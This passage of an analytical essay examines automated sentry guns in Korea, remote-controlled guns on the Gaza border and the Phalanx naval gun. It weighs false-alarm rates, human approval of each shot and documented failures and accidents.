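The two sides may also be describing different versions. Once a machine can track a person and aim, automatic fire needs little more than extra software and an electric trigger, so Samsung could have added or removed it without changing how the robot looked. Most likely, the early design had an automatic mode and the unit in the 2010 trial needed a person to fire it. None of these accounts describes the gun firing at an intruder in either mode.

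### DoDAAM's Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, was much more open about automatic fire. It completed the Super aEgis II in 2010 and, according to SIPRI, originally designed the gun to carry out every step on its own, including questioning and warning the person it had found. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the gun's features.

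The Super aEgis 2 is also a more powerful weapon. It carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, a 40 mm grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles, and can turn in a full circle. A gyroscope corrects the aim after recoil, and the mount can ride on a vehicle, according to New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2*. DoDAAM says the weapon can detect a person up to 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night.

Sentry guns of this kind recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. SIPRI cites reports that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under outer clothes and that DoDAAM was working on software to recognise uniforms. Neither would fully solve the problem, because an unarmed man in uniform may be trying to defect and an infiltrator may wear civilian clothes.

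Prospective buyers of DoDAAM's sentry gun reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. In response, DoDAAM let owners set the gun to work with a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then fires it by hand. According to DoDAAM, every customer at the time had chosen that mode. SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported customers, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

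These buyers could have had automatic fire and turned it down, which is better evidence of what armies want than the argument over the SGR-A1. But this account comes from the manufacturer, DoDAAM, which had reason to reassure the public. An owner could also change the firing mode in a crisis without telling anyone.

### A hundred false alarms for each intruder

A buyer might want a person to confirm each shot because most alarms could be false. In an invented example, a detector monitoring a stretch of fence wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless movements, such as deer, branches in the wind or a friendly patrol, and there are 10,000 such movements for each intruder. Even if the detector never misses an intruder, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

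The general rule uses the false alarm rate F and the hit rate H from signal detection theory. If N is the number of harmless movements for each intruder, then

false alarms per true alarm = F × N / H

In the example this is 0.01 × 10,000 / 1 = 100. If the detector caught only 90% of intruders, the figure would rise to 111. Because intruders are so rare, about 99% of the detector's alarms are false, even though it classifies 99% of harmless movements correctly.

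A surveillance system can still be useful with 100 false alarms for every real one. A guard looks at 101 pictures, dismisses 100 and sends a patrol to investigate the last. The work is tedious, and he may start to dismiss alarms without looking properly, but each false alarm takes only a few seconds.

An automatic gun with the same detector would open fire on 100 harmless things for each intruder. To cut this to one wrong shooting for every 100 intruders, the detector would have to flag only one harmless movement in a million, a rate 10,000 times lower. A more cautious setting would reduce wrong shootings but miss more intruders.

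Having a person check each alarm helps a great deal, though perhaps less than expected. If he wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false alarms, there is still one wrong shot for every intruder. Even that figure assumes his mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but both rely on the same cameras, so fog that makes a bush look like a crouching man to the software may fool him too. He does better if he can use other information, for example by calling out to the figure or checking whether a patrol is in the area.

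The example also shows how much it matters whether the operator is "in the loop" or "on the loop". An operator in the loop must approve each shot, so the gun doesn't fire if he is distracted. If he is on the loop, he can only veto shots, so he has to stop 100 wrong shootings for each right one, and a single lapse may kill someone.

Many of the false alarms would be animals, and shooting a deer does limited harm, but people are a harder problem. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. With this rule, the software doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but a defector or a lost South Korean soldier also becomes a target. A better camera would not prevent that mistake, because the detector has correctly identified the person as human.

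### Can a sentry gun deter war?

Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that automatic sentry guns could make war in Korea less likely. He reasoned that states often start wars because their leaders expect to gain something and think they have a good chance of winning, so a stronger defence discourages attack. Tired, frightened or demoralised guards weaken the defence, and a robot that raises the alarm would strengthen it even if a person had to approve each shot.

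He then argued that automatic fire would strengthen it further. One operator can handle only a few guns at once, so a wave of attackers or intrusions at several points might overwhelm the operator. A sniper could escape in the time it takes to get approval to fire. South Korea's forces are spread along 250 km, and Seoul is only 35 miles to the south, so its troops must hold the line until reinforcements arrive.

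This argument is strongest for a large attack. In the invented example there were 10,000 harmless movements for each hostile one. During an invasion there might be as many hostile movements as harmless ones, and the same detector would then raise only one false alarm for every 100 true ones. On a quiet night automatic fire is much more dangerous and speed matters less. An infiltrator walking at 4 km/h takes 24 minutes to cover a mile, so if the cameras spot him at their full night range, a person has plenty of time to check the picture and challenge him. Neither Samsung's worry about sleeping guards, which applies to quiet nights, nor Velez-Green's worry about overwhelmed operators, which applies to battle, supports leaving a gun in automatic mode all year.

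Opponents of autonomous weapons, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, fear that states will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. Velez-Green answered that a fixed gun with a short range can't be used to invade another country. He proposed that states limit defensive robots to such guns on their borders and agree on ways to verify this. His answer works well for the SGR-A1, but less well for the Super aEgis II, which can also be mounted on a vehicle.

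He was less persuasive about people the gun might shoot by mistake. He wrote that the DMZ has no civilians and that most North Korean refugees go through China. He added that a supervisor could switch off a faulty gun over the communications link or by hand, but conceded that this might not save the first victims. According to SIPRI, some legal scholars accept automatic fire where an army can reasonably assume that no civilians will be present, while others consider it unlawful anywhere if the weapon cannot recognise civilians.

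The guns may also be too weak to deter an invasion. According to The Register's 2007 article *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, artillery, tanks or even an infantry company's heavier weapons could easily destroy a fixed machine-gun post, and the SGR-A1 would probably serve as a "sacrificial tripwire" in a real war. Hamas disabled remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border in 2023, which supports this concern. A tripwire still has some value because it alerts defenders to an attack, but it can do that without automatic fire.

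Velez-Green's case for automatic guns is also in tension with his belief that South Korea could not publicly admit to having them. North Korea's leaders can be deterred only by a weapon they believe exists, so guns that Seoul denied having would deter them only to the extent that they disbelieved the denial. And if a gun fired by mistake on a North Korean patrol, it could start the kind of clash he hoped it would prevent.

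### The plan for 2040

In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, the defence minister, announced a cut in guards from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. The cut applies to the general outposts, the line of posts along the fence just south of the DMZ. If the soldiers were spread evenly over 250 km, there would be 24 per kilometre instead of 88, split between day and night shifts.

The main reason is a shortage of young men. The active-duty force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes. Ahn expects the number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 in the coming years, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. The newspaper links the lower figure to 118,000 births in 2023, but that is too few to produce 160,000 conscripts. The birth figure probably covers only boys, who will turn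 20 in 2043. This fits a forecast cited by Stars and Stripes of 100,000 eligible men a year by 2045.

Falling birth rates, which The Register already cited as a motive in 2007, are a reason to automate sentry duty even if machines watch no better than people do. But an armed robot helps only if it needs fewer people than the guards it replaces, and it may not. SIPRI reports that each SGR-A1 required at least an operator and a commander, or at least six soldiers a day over three eight-hour shifts. Velez-Green imagined operators who would each monitor several guns, which would save far more soldiers. How many guns one person can handle depends largely on the number of false alarms.

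Under the 2026 plan, AI surveillance will find intruders and mobile units of soldiers will respond to them, according to The Korea Times. Neither newspaper mentions guns that fire by themselves. An earlier purchase also automated border surveillance. *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, by Dominguez and Cazalet, describes a robot that runs on a rail and a system that analyses video and sound.

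South Korea is still interested in automated guns. The American company Allen Control Systems announced a contract to supply the South Korean armed forces with an undisclosed number of Bullfrog gun stations, which Janes calls autonomous. It's unclear whether they have anything to do with the border.

The plan may not save money either. Conscripts are cheap, and the ministry wants about 50,000 technical specialists to operate advanced weapons. It expects to pay staff sergeants around 40 million won ($27,000) a year, and more senior ones up to 70 million. Ahn aimed to get presidential approval for the wider reform in the second half of 2026.

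A more immediate doubt is whether the military has enough computing capacity. It estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI software, and it has between 500 and 600, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. In 2025 the military dropped a plan to buy 320 more because it had nowhere suitable to put them. Security rules forbid it to use commercial cloud services. A new military data centre would have to be underground and protected against chemical attack and electromagnetic pulses, and would cost more than 2 trillion won (about $1.35 billion).

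The estimate of 50,000 chips is for military AI as a whole, although the newspaper presents the shortage as a threat to the cut in guards. Software that spots a person on camera needs much less computing power than a large language model and can run on a small processor near the camera. The shortage is therefore more likely to hold back ambitious uses, such as training new models or analysing the whole border at once. Whether 6,000 guards are enough will depend more on how many intruders the cameras miss, how many false alarms they send, and how quickly a mobile unit can reach the fence.

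## Remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border

Since about 2008, Israel has guarded its 60 km border with the Gaza Strip partly with machine guns on towers, which soldiers aim and fire from a control room. The army calls the system Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "see-shoot", and its maker, the Israeli arms company Rafael, sells it as Sentry-Tech. The Israeli guns have killed people, while there is no record of South Korea's SGR-A1 firing at an intruder. The Israeli guns failed on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that then ruled Gaza, broke through the fence. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages.

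### What the guns do by themselves

Each tower holds a remote weapon station, a gun on a motorised mount that a person elsewhere aims and fires using a screen. The gun is a 7.62 mm or 12.7 mm machine gun under a bulletproof canopy, according to Defense Update's *Lethal Presence*. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* adds that the larger gun can cover a zone 1 to 1.5 km deep and that a fibre-optic cable connects the station to its operators.

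Cameras and sensors on the ground and in the air pick up movement near the fence. Lookouts, most of them women of 19 or 20, study the pictures and decide whether someone is suspicious. When they designate a target, the guns within range turn towards it, and one operator can control several. An officer must authorise the shot before the operator fires. The system keeps a human in the loop, since the machine helps with detection and does the first, rough aiming, while people identify the target and decide whether to shoot.

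The system saved time mainly by giving the lookouts a weapon. Before, they could follow a suspect on screen but had to call in a patrol or an aircraft from another unit, and by then the suspect had often disappeared.

The army may have wanted the guns to work without human input eventually. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007) described "automated kill zones" in which an operator still pushed the button. TRT World quotes Opall-Rome as saying that the designers meant the system to work without human input, but that officers would have to approve each shot until commanders trusted the sensors and the young operators. Rafael maintained that a person always made the final decision. Human approval was still the practice on 7 October 2023, when a lookout got clearance before firing one of the guns.

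### Fewer patrols

Israel withdrew its troops and settlers from Gaza in September 2005. Before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, said that troops outside the fence would have less room to manoeuvre and would have to rely on constant surveillance to gain time. "We can't allow ourselves to be sitting ducks," he said. Patrols were easy to ambush because they kept to a schedule. An officer told The Times of Israel that the army therefore did not routinely send soldiers along the southern part of the fence, and used cameras, remote-controlled guns and unmanned vehicles instead.

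The remote-controlled guns put their operators out of reach of snipers and roadside bombs, which is a good argument for moving the gunner away from the gun. Defense Update calls the guns "instrumental" in keeping Hamas fighters away from the border, but gives no casualty figures from before and after they were installed.

Staffing was another motive. Shlomo Brom, a retired general, told The National in 2010 that combat units were short of men, and that women could operate the guns without breaking a social taboo against risking women's lives. But when the first gun went up, an army official said it was "not supposed to replace soldiers on the ground", Greenberg reported in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*.

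The army later thinned out its troops. According to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?*, the army expected armed Jaguar patrol robots to replace a battalion. An officer later told the Israeli broadcaster N12 that the barrier had two robots, which patrolled when journalists came and otherwise did nothing.

### Deaths near the fence

The Israeli army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed. The National reported that Israeli media put the number at several dozen by 2010. The army acknowledged killing at least two people in December 2009, several hundred metres inside Gaza. It enforced an unmarked no-go zone up to 300 metres into Gaza and drew wide criticism for shooting civilians who entered it.

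One military official told Greenberg that the system would let soldiers distinguish "between terrorists and innocent civilians" and that they would not fire needlessly. A senior official quoted by Defense Industry Daily took a harder line: "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence." If being near the fence is grounds for shooting, a farmer gets little protection from an operator who can tell him from a fighter.

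Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 that remote weapons could produce a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Bar Keren, a 20-year-old operator, told the newspaper Haaretz that using the joystick to kill was "no simple matter". Microphones on the towers let operators hear the shot. Finding out whether distance made these soldiers more or less careful would require the army's records of each shot and whom it hit.

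### The morning of 7 October

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. JNS reported that, by the army's count, some 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. The rockets drove soldiers into shelters. Meanwhile, small drones dropped explosives on communication towers and remote-controlled guns, and snipers shot at cameras and the guns' exposed ammunition boxes, according to *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023).

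The army base at Nahal Oz was less than a kilometre from the fence. The BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* draws on what the army told bereaved families. Around 6:40, an officer in the control room tried to shoot remotely at gunmen crossing the border. The screens then began to go dark as attackers fired at the cameras. Shortly after seven, gunmen were at the control room door.

At Yiftach, another outpost, a lookout named Isabella Sanger arrived as a reinforcement and heard that all five guns were out of action. Sanger, who knew the old system, tested them anyway, found one whose camera still worked and fired a trial round. Later she saw attackers fleeing in a stolen army vehicle and opened fire. They left the vehicle and hid, so she waited until they reached the fence and killed them there, according to Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*.

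Accounts differ on how much damage the drones did. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones, which crash into their targets, caused no significant damage to the border defences. But most reports of destroyed guns describe drones that dropped explosives, so both may be right. Israel National News reported that a later investigation also found that drones had disabled observation systems.

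### Missed warnings, missing soldiers and exposed guns

Better guns would not have corrected the army's underestimate of the attack. The cameras had already shown much of what Hamas was preparing. An army inquiry covered by Israel National News found that lookouts had reported unusual movements to the Gaza Division, the force responsible for the border, but that its officers did not recognise them as preparations for an attack. The army also had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan. Even so, its Southern Command assumed that, at worst, about 70 people would infiltrate at two places, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, an account of the inquiries that the army released in February 2025.

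The border also had very few soldiers, 767 along its whole length when the attack began, according to Noticias de Israel. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports the army's findings that Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers present, about half the weekday number, and that only 81 of them were combat troops. One sentry guarded the base. Its machine guns were locked in a storeroom, its tank crews were not on standby, and nobody had ever practised defending the base itself.

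The guns stood in fixed places on towers, and "everyone knows where they are", the former intelligence officer Avner Barnea said in Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*. According to N12's investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, commanders had asked to replace the outdated machine guns with naval-style cannons, but the army refused because of the cost.

An officer told N12 that the fence was meant only to delay attackers by 15 minutes. The defence ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltrators, not a mass breach with explosives, and that the sensors did give early warning. A delay helps only if soldiers arrive before it ends. Hamas had estimated that a tank would need 15 minutes to reach Nahal Oz, and planned to capture the base in that time.

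Carchidi, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that 7 October was a failure of human strategy rather than technology, since Hamas found ways around equipment that otherwise worked as designed. Strategy does explain the missing soldiers, but the technology also failed, because a border gun has to survive the enemy's first move and cheap drones were a known threat by 2023. The two failures were connected. The inquiries found that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops behind it, although it had also moved soldiers to the West Bank. Losing the guns therefore did far more harm than it would have on a well-manned border.

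### Would automatic fire have helped?

An automatic gun would have kept working after some kinds of damage that stop a remote-controlled one, but not after others.

| What the attackers put out of action | Remote-controlled gun | Gun that can fire by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the control room | Stops | Keeps firing if its own sensors and power work |
| Operators or control room | Stops unless another room can take over | Keeps firing, and possibly no one can stop it |
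| Gun's camera | Operator can no longer aim properly | Stops unless other sensors can guide it |
| Gun or its ammunition | Stops | Stops |

The evidence from the two bases points more to failed cameras than to failed links between the guns and their operators. At Nahal Oz the screens went dark while gunmen were shooting at the cameras, and at Yiftach the gun that still had a working camera responded to its operator's commands. Automatic fire would have made little difference in these cases. It might have helped at Nahal Oz after seven, when the lookouts had to leave their screens, but by then the attackers had crossed the fence.

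Speed is a better argument for autonomy here than on the quiet Korean border. Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through* reports an army inquiry's finding that the zone closed to Palestinians had shrunk from a kilometre to 100 metres over a decade of ceasefire agreements. A man running at 12 km/h covers a kilometre in five minutes but 100 metres in 30 seconds. In those 30 seconds the lookout had to notice him, decide he was hostile, get an officer's approval and shoot, while others were running at the fence elsewhere. While they remained intact, automatic guns could have fired sooner and at more places at once.

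Automated guns would also have had to distinguish attackers from other people. An Israeli drone that reached Nahal Oz shortly before eight attacked slowly because its operators struggled to tell soldiers from Hamas fighters. Helicopter pilots spared a stolen army vehicle in case it held captives. Unarmed people from Gaza came through the breaches to loot. The attackers took hostages back the same way, so a gun set to fire at anyone crossing the fence would have fired at the hostages too.

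Spare cameras, guns that the army could hide or move, and protection from drones would have dealt with the actual damage more directly. Eviatar Matania, a former head of Israel's cyber directorate, told Globes that such defences always need backup systems. The border had observation balloons as backups, but several were out of order, including the one at Nahal Oz, which was due for repair the next day.

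### The new lines

Some of the army's lessons concern soldiers. The Nahal Oz inquiry recommended keeping a minimum force at the outpost at all times and no longer mixing several units in one base.

Israel has also moved its defences into Gaza. Under the October 2025 ceasefire, its troops withdrew to the "yellow line", which leaves them in control of more than half the territory. By July 2026 they had built over 14 miles (23 km) of earthen barrier near the line, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026). The army says the barrier and a surrounding "security zone" with surveillance technology protect its troops and nearby Israeli towns. It has not disclosed what equipment the zone contains, so it is unclear whether this includes remote-controlled guns.

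Israeli forces have killed people who approached or crossed the line, including children and other civilians who seemed unaware of it. The army says it fires on suspected militants who threaten its troops, and that it is marking the line more clearly to prevent harm. But some soldiers have said they don't always know whom they are shooting at and have orders to kill anyone who crosses. Such an order would be easy to automate because it removes most of the judgement expected of a human operator.

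Israel is also automating the lookouts' work. An AI system from ESC BAZ that detects and tracks movement day and night is already in service along the borders, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. In January 2026 Israel Aerospace Industries presented a more ambitious network of sensors, armed drones and ground robots under a small team of operators. The company's chief executive, Boaz Levy, called it "autonomous" and "highly survivable" and said it drew on the failures of 7 October, according to CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system*. Moving drones are harder to target in advance than towers. So far the only evidence for the system is the company's own tests and a demonstration to officers, and CTech does not specify who would approve a strike.

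### Smart Shooter

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes sights and gun mounts that use AI to help a person aim. In September 2022 the Israeli army installed one of its devices at a checkpoint in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank where Israeli settlers also live. The device can fire stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas. The army said it was testing remote-controlled crowd dispersal and would not use live ammunition.

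OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports that human rights groups and local activists feared the device would harm civilians in a crowded area. It also states that the device "autonomously tracks and fires at targets", but the claim about firing is doubtful because the army described the device as remote-controlled. The activists' concern holds even if an operator does the firing, since sponge-tipped bullets can blind or kill at close range, and steadier aim protects bystanders only if the operator has picked the right person and has good reason to shoot.

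Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI-Enabled Military Technology in Gaza Conflict* reported that the army later used the company's sights on rifles and machine guns to shoot down drones in Gaza. Automated aiming is much easier to justify against small drones, which are hard to hit by hand and carry nobody. In 2026 Israel expanded its use of the SMASH Hopper, a remote weapon station that gives an operator similar help with aiming, according to All Israel News. The need is greatest in the north, where the Lebanese group Hezbollah attacks with drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

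The Hopper fits on tripods, light vehicles and robots as well as fixed masts, so the army can move it before an enemy learns where it is. It can also shoot at the kind of drone that bombed the towers in 2023. It may have to do so in the south too, because Ynet's *IDF warns Hamas racing to build FPV drone threat* (2026) reported in May that Hamas was trying to build up a similar drone force.

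## Phalanx, the ship's gun that fires without an order

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that gives American and allied warships a last defence against missiles that longer-range weapons have missed. A ship may have only a few seconds to stop such a missile. In automatic mode, Phalanx selects a target, opens fire and stops firing without an order, and an operator can only interrupt it. According to Kunstmann (2025) in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, the gun is automated because the Navy wanted "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

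The American company General Dynamics developed Phalanx from an army anti-aircraft gun with six rotating barrels. The Navy first tried it at sea in 1973 and put it into service in 1980. In one series of tests, it shot down every missile fired at an old destroyer, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. SIPRI traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and finds that the operating principle has not changed since.

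### One engagement

The search radar on top of the mount turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each direction every two-thirds of a second. It picks up a missile about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away. Software joins the successive positions into a track and applies three tests:

1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Is it on a course that could hit the ship?
3. Is its speed between a set minimum and maximum?

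Phalanx applies three tests to how an object moves and ignores anything that fails any of them. It does not read identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, so it treats a friendly aircraft that moves like a missile as a missile.

A second radar locks onto the target at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two miles. The gun has to aim well ahead of a missile, because a shell needs at least 1.3 seconds to cover the gun's effective range of 1,490 metres, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second moves about 400 metres in that time. The radar tracks both the outgoing shells and the missile, and the computer measures the gap between them and shifts the barrels to close it. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. Gunners using the Mark 14 gunsight in the 1940s had to judge their misses themselves.

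The shells contain no explosive. Their heavy metal cores either set off the missile's warhead or punch holes in its body, and the rush of air then tears it apart. Phalanx counts a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing.

NavWeaps reports that the software can handle up to six threats at a time, but the system has only one gun. At the later models' rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts 21 seconds. Reloading the first version took 10 to 30 minutes. Automation lets a ship react very quickly, but Phalanx still gives it only a limited defence against a saturation attack. The Navy has since put the same radar on SeaRAM, a missile launcher with a longer range than the gun.

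### What the crew decides

The crew loads the gun, switches it on and selects stand-by, manual or automatic mode. On stand-by the gun does not fire, and in manual mode a person gives the order to fire. The crew can change the speed limits by hand. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from shooting into its own ship.

SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally operate with a human on the loop, but the supervisor has little time to step in. If Phalanx opens fire at two miles, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second reaches the ship 12 seconds later. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and react, the gun can fire up to 150 shells in that time.

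Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of such a weapon: the operator must understand how it selects targets, know the surrounding situation, and be able to question its choice. A well-trained Phalanx operator can meet the first two before an attack. The third is almost impossible once the gun is in automatic mode and a missile is close. The most important human decision is therefore whether to switch to automatic, and an officer usually has to make it before knowing whether anyone will attack.

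### Seconds to impact

The time left before impact is the missile's distance divided by its speed. The table compares a missile just below the speed of sound with one three times as fast, and gives distances in nautical miles.

| Step | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar finds the missile | 10 miles (18.5 km) | 62 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Second radar locks on | 5 miles (9.3 km) | 31 seconds | 10 seconds |
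| Gun opens fire | 2 miles (3.7 km) | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Missile enters effective range | 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

If haze, jamming or a nearby coast hides the missile until it is 5 km away, the slower missile arrives in about 17 seconds and the faster one in under 6. The crew has even less time to act, because the gun should be firing by the time the missile comes within 1.5 km. They have less than 12 seconds for the slower missile, and less than 4 for the faster one, to notice it, confirm that it is hostile and order fire.

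The British Rapier missile system, which SIPRI cites as an example of fast automated defence, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Even that would be too slow against the faster missile at 5 km, and people who had to confer before firing could not do much better.

The need to fire without an order is less clear against the slower missile. A machine has to track and aim, since no one can steer a stream of shells onto a missile by hand in a few seconds. Giving the order to fire is easier. An alert operator who sees the missile at 10 miles has most of a minute to approve the shot, and he might manage it even at 5 km. The case for removing his approval is strongest when the missile is supersonic, appears late or arrives with several others.

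Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank or other armoured vehicle. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models in SIPRI's survey were designed to complete the engagement alone, because a person could not approve or supervise it in time.

### A gun on stand-by

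The attack on the American frigate USS *Stark* shows how long a real crew can take to respond. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The Navy's inquiry reconstructed the attack minute by minute. The Navy released a copy of the report under freedom of information law, with the investigators' opinions blacked out (U.S. Navy, 2018).

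At about 9:03 p.m. a petty officer asked permission to warn the aircraft by radio. The officer in charge of the control room answered, "No, wait". At 9:05 the fighter, 32.5 nautical miles away, turned towards the ship. Nobody in the control room noticed until the officer saw the turn two minutes later, at about the time the pilot launched his first missile. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and at first took it for something on the water. He called "missile inbound" at about 9:09, but the message never reached the officer. The first missile struck within that minute and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

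Each of these steps took longer than the 17 seconds in the example. After the officer agreed to arm the launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar), a sailor had to go up on deck to arm them. This took about 45 seconds, during which a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 13.5 km.

Phalanx could have reacted faster, but it was on stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 without telling the officer in charge. A colleague sent someone to look for him at 9:04. Steadiness is another common reason to automate, but it didn't help here because people still had to turn the gun on.

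Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* argues that the gun might have stopped both if the crew had also turned the ship. A wrongly connected wire had intermittently made the gun fail a routine test, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, was more confident, concluding that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

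The crew's timings are also a poor measure of what people can do, because they come from a single crew that did not expect an attack from Iraq, then almost an ally. Three days earlier another Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer USS *Coontz*. The destroyer's crew took the threat seriously and, without waiting for an attack, asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

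### Simple rules for an empty sea

The *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the gun was normally kept in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that posed no threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

His worry was reasonable in general. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 attack missions over the Gulf in nine months, almost always against other ships, and American aircraft flew there too. But the risk to the fighter that night was probably small. The crew first expected it to pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and later no closer than four. Both distances were beyond the roughly two nautical miles at which Phalanx opens fire.

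The three tests work at sea because very few things fly low and fast straight at a warship. The minimum speed can rule out birds and most helicopters, and the heading test rules out aircraft that are passing by. The hypothetical border detector had to sort through 10,000 harmless movements for each intruder. A ship in open water during a missile attack faces far fewer, so even a crude rule can have a low rate of false alarms.

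The exceptions are mainly friendly aircraft, such as one returning to the ship or flying over it on an exercise. Better radar or faster aiming would not help the gun with these. The crew must know they are coming and either keep the gun out of automatic mode or keep the aircraft away from it.

### At sea since 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles from the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. The *Missouri* launched chaff, and the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the cloud. About four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. The damage was slight because the ships were more than twice the gun's effective range apart, and the shells had lost most of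 their energy.

The Department of Defense places the burst in a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi missile. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the *Gloucester* destroyed that missile before dawn, when the *Jarrett* was too far away to fire, and the burst came that afternoon. Another British ship had seen smoke from a burning oil well and wrongly reported a missile. The *Missouri* launched chaff in response, and the *Jarrett*'s gun fired at it. If this more detailed account is right, the gun's mistaken fire resulted from a human false alarm.

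The Pentagon wrote that the gun "malfunctioned" but did not explain how. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a working speed test should have rejected it. But even a gun with no fault could have hit the *Missouri* while shooting at a real missile between the two ships. The stops protect the ship that carries the gun, and none of the three tests checks what lies behind the target.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 Intruder west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a practice target for the ship's Phalanx, but the gun's radar locked onto the aircraft instead. Both crewmen ejected and survived. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Japanese inquiry later blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its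 position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

Officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which determines how easy the mistake was to avoid. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the longer cable would have put roughly 25 seconds between aircraft and target, so the officer needed only to wait. The shorter cable would have left about half a second, making the exercise dangerous from the start.

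The gun was in manual control when it shot down the Intruder, and a person gave the order to fire, NavWeaps reports. National Security Journal is therefore misleading when it presents the loss as a warning about fully automated weapons. The machine contributed by tracking the wrong object, but the plane was shot down because a person gave the order, a step meant to prevent such mistakes.

Phalanx Block 1B, a later version, has a heat-sensing camera that lets operators look at a target before firing. The US Navy had converted all its Phalanx guns to Block 1B by the end of its 2015 financial year, according to Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*. The camera could help a crew avoid another accident like the *Yugiri*'s, since crews don't have to fire instantly in an exercise, but it helps much less when a missile is five seconds away.

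The destroyer USS *Gravely* used Phalanx in the Red Sea in January 2024 against a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The missile had got past the ship's Aegis combat system, which directs its longer-range weapons, and came within a mile before the gun destroyed it, National Security Journal reports. At 300 metres a second, it would have been five or six seconds from impact. This is the best combat evidence for the Navy's claim about speed, though a single interception can't show how often the gun succeeds.

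### Phalanx on land

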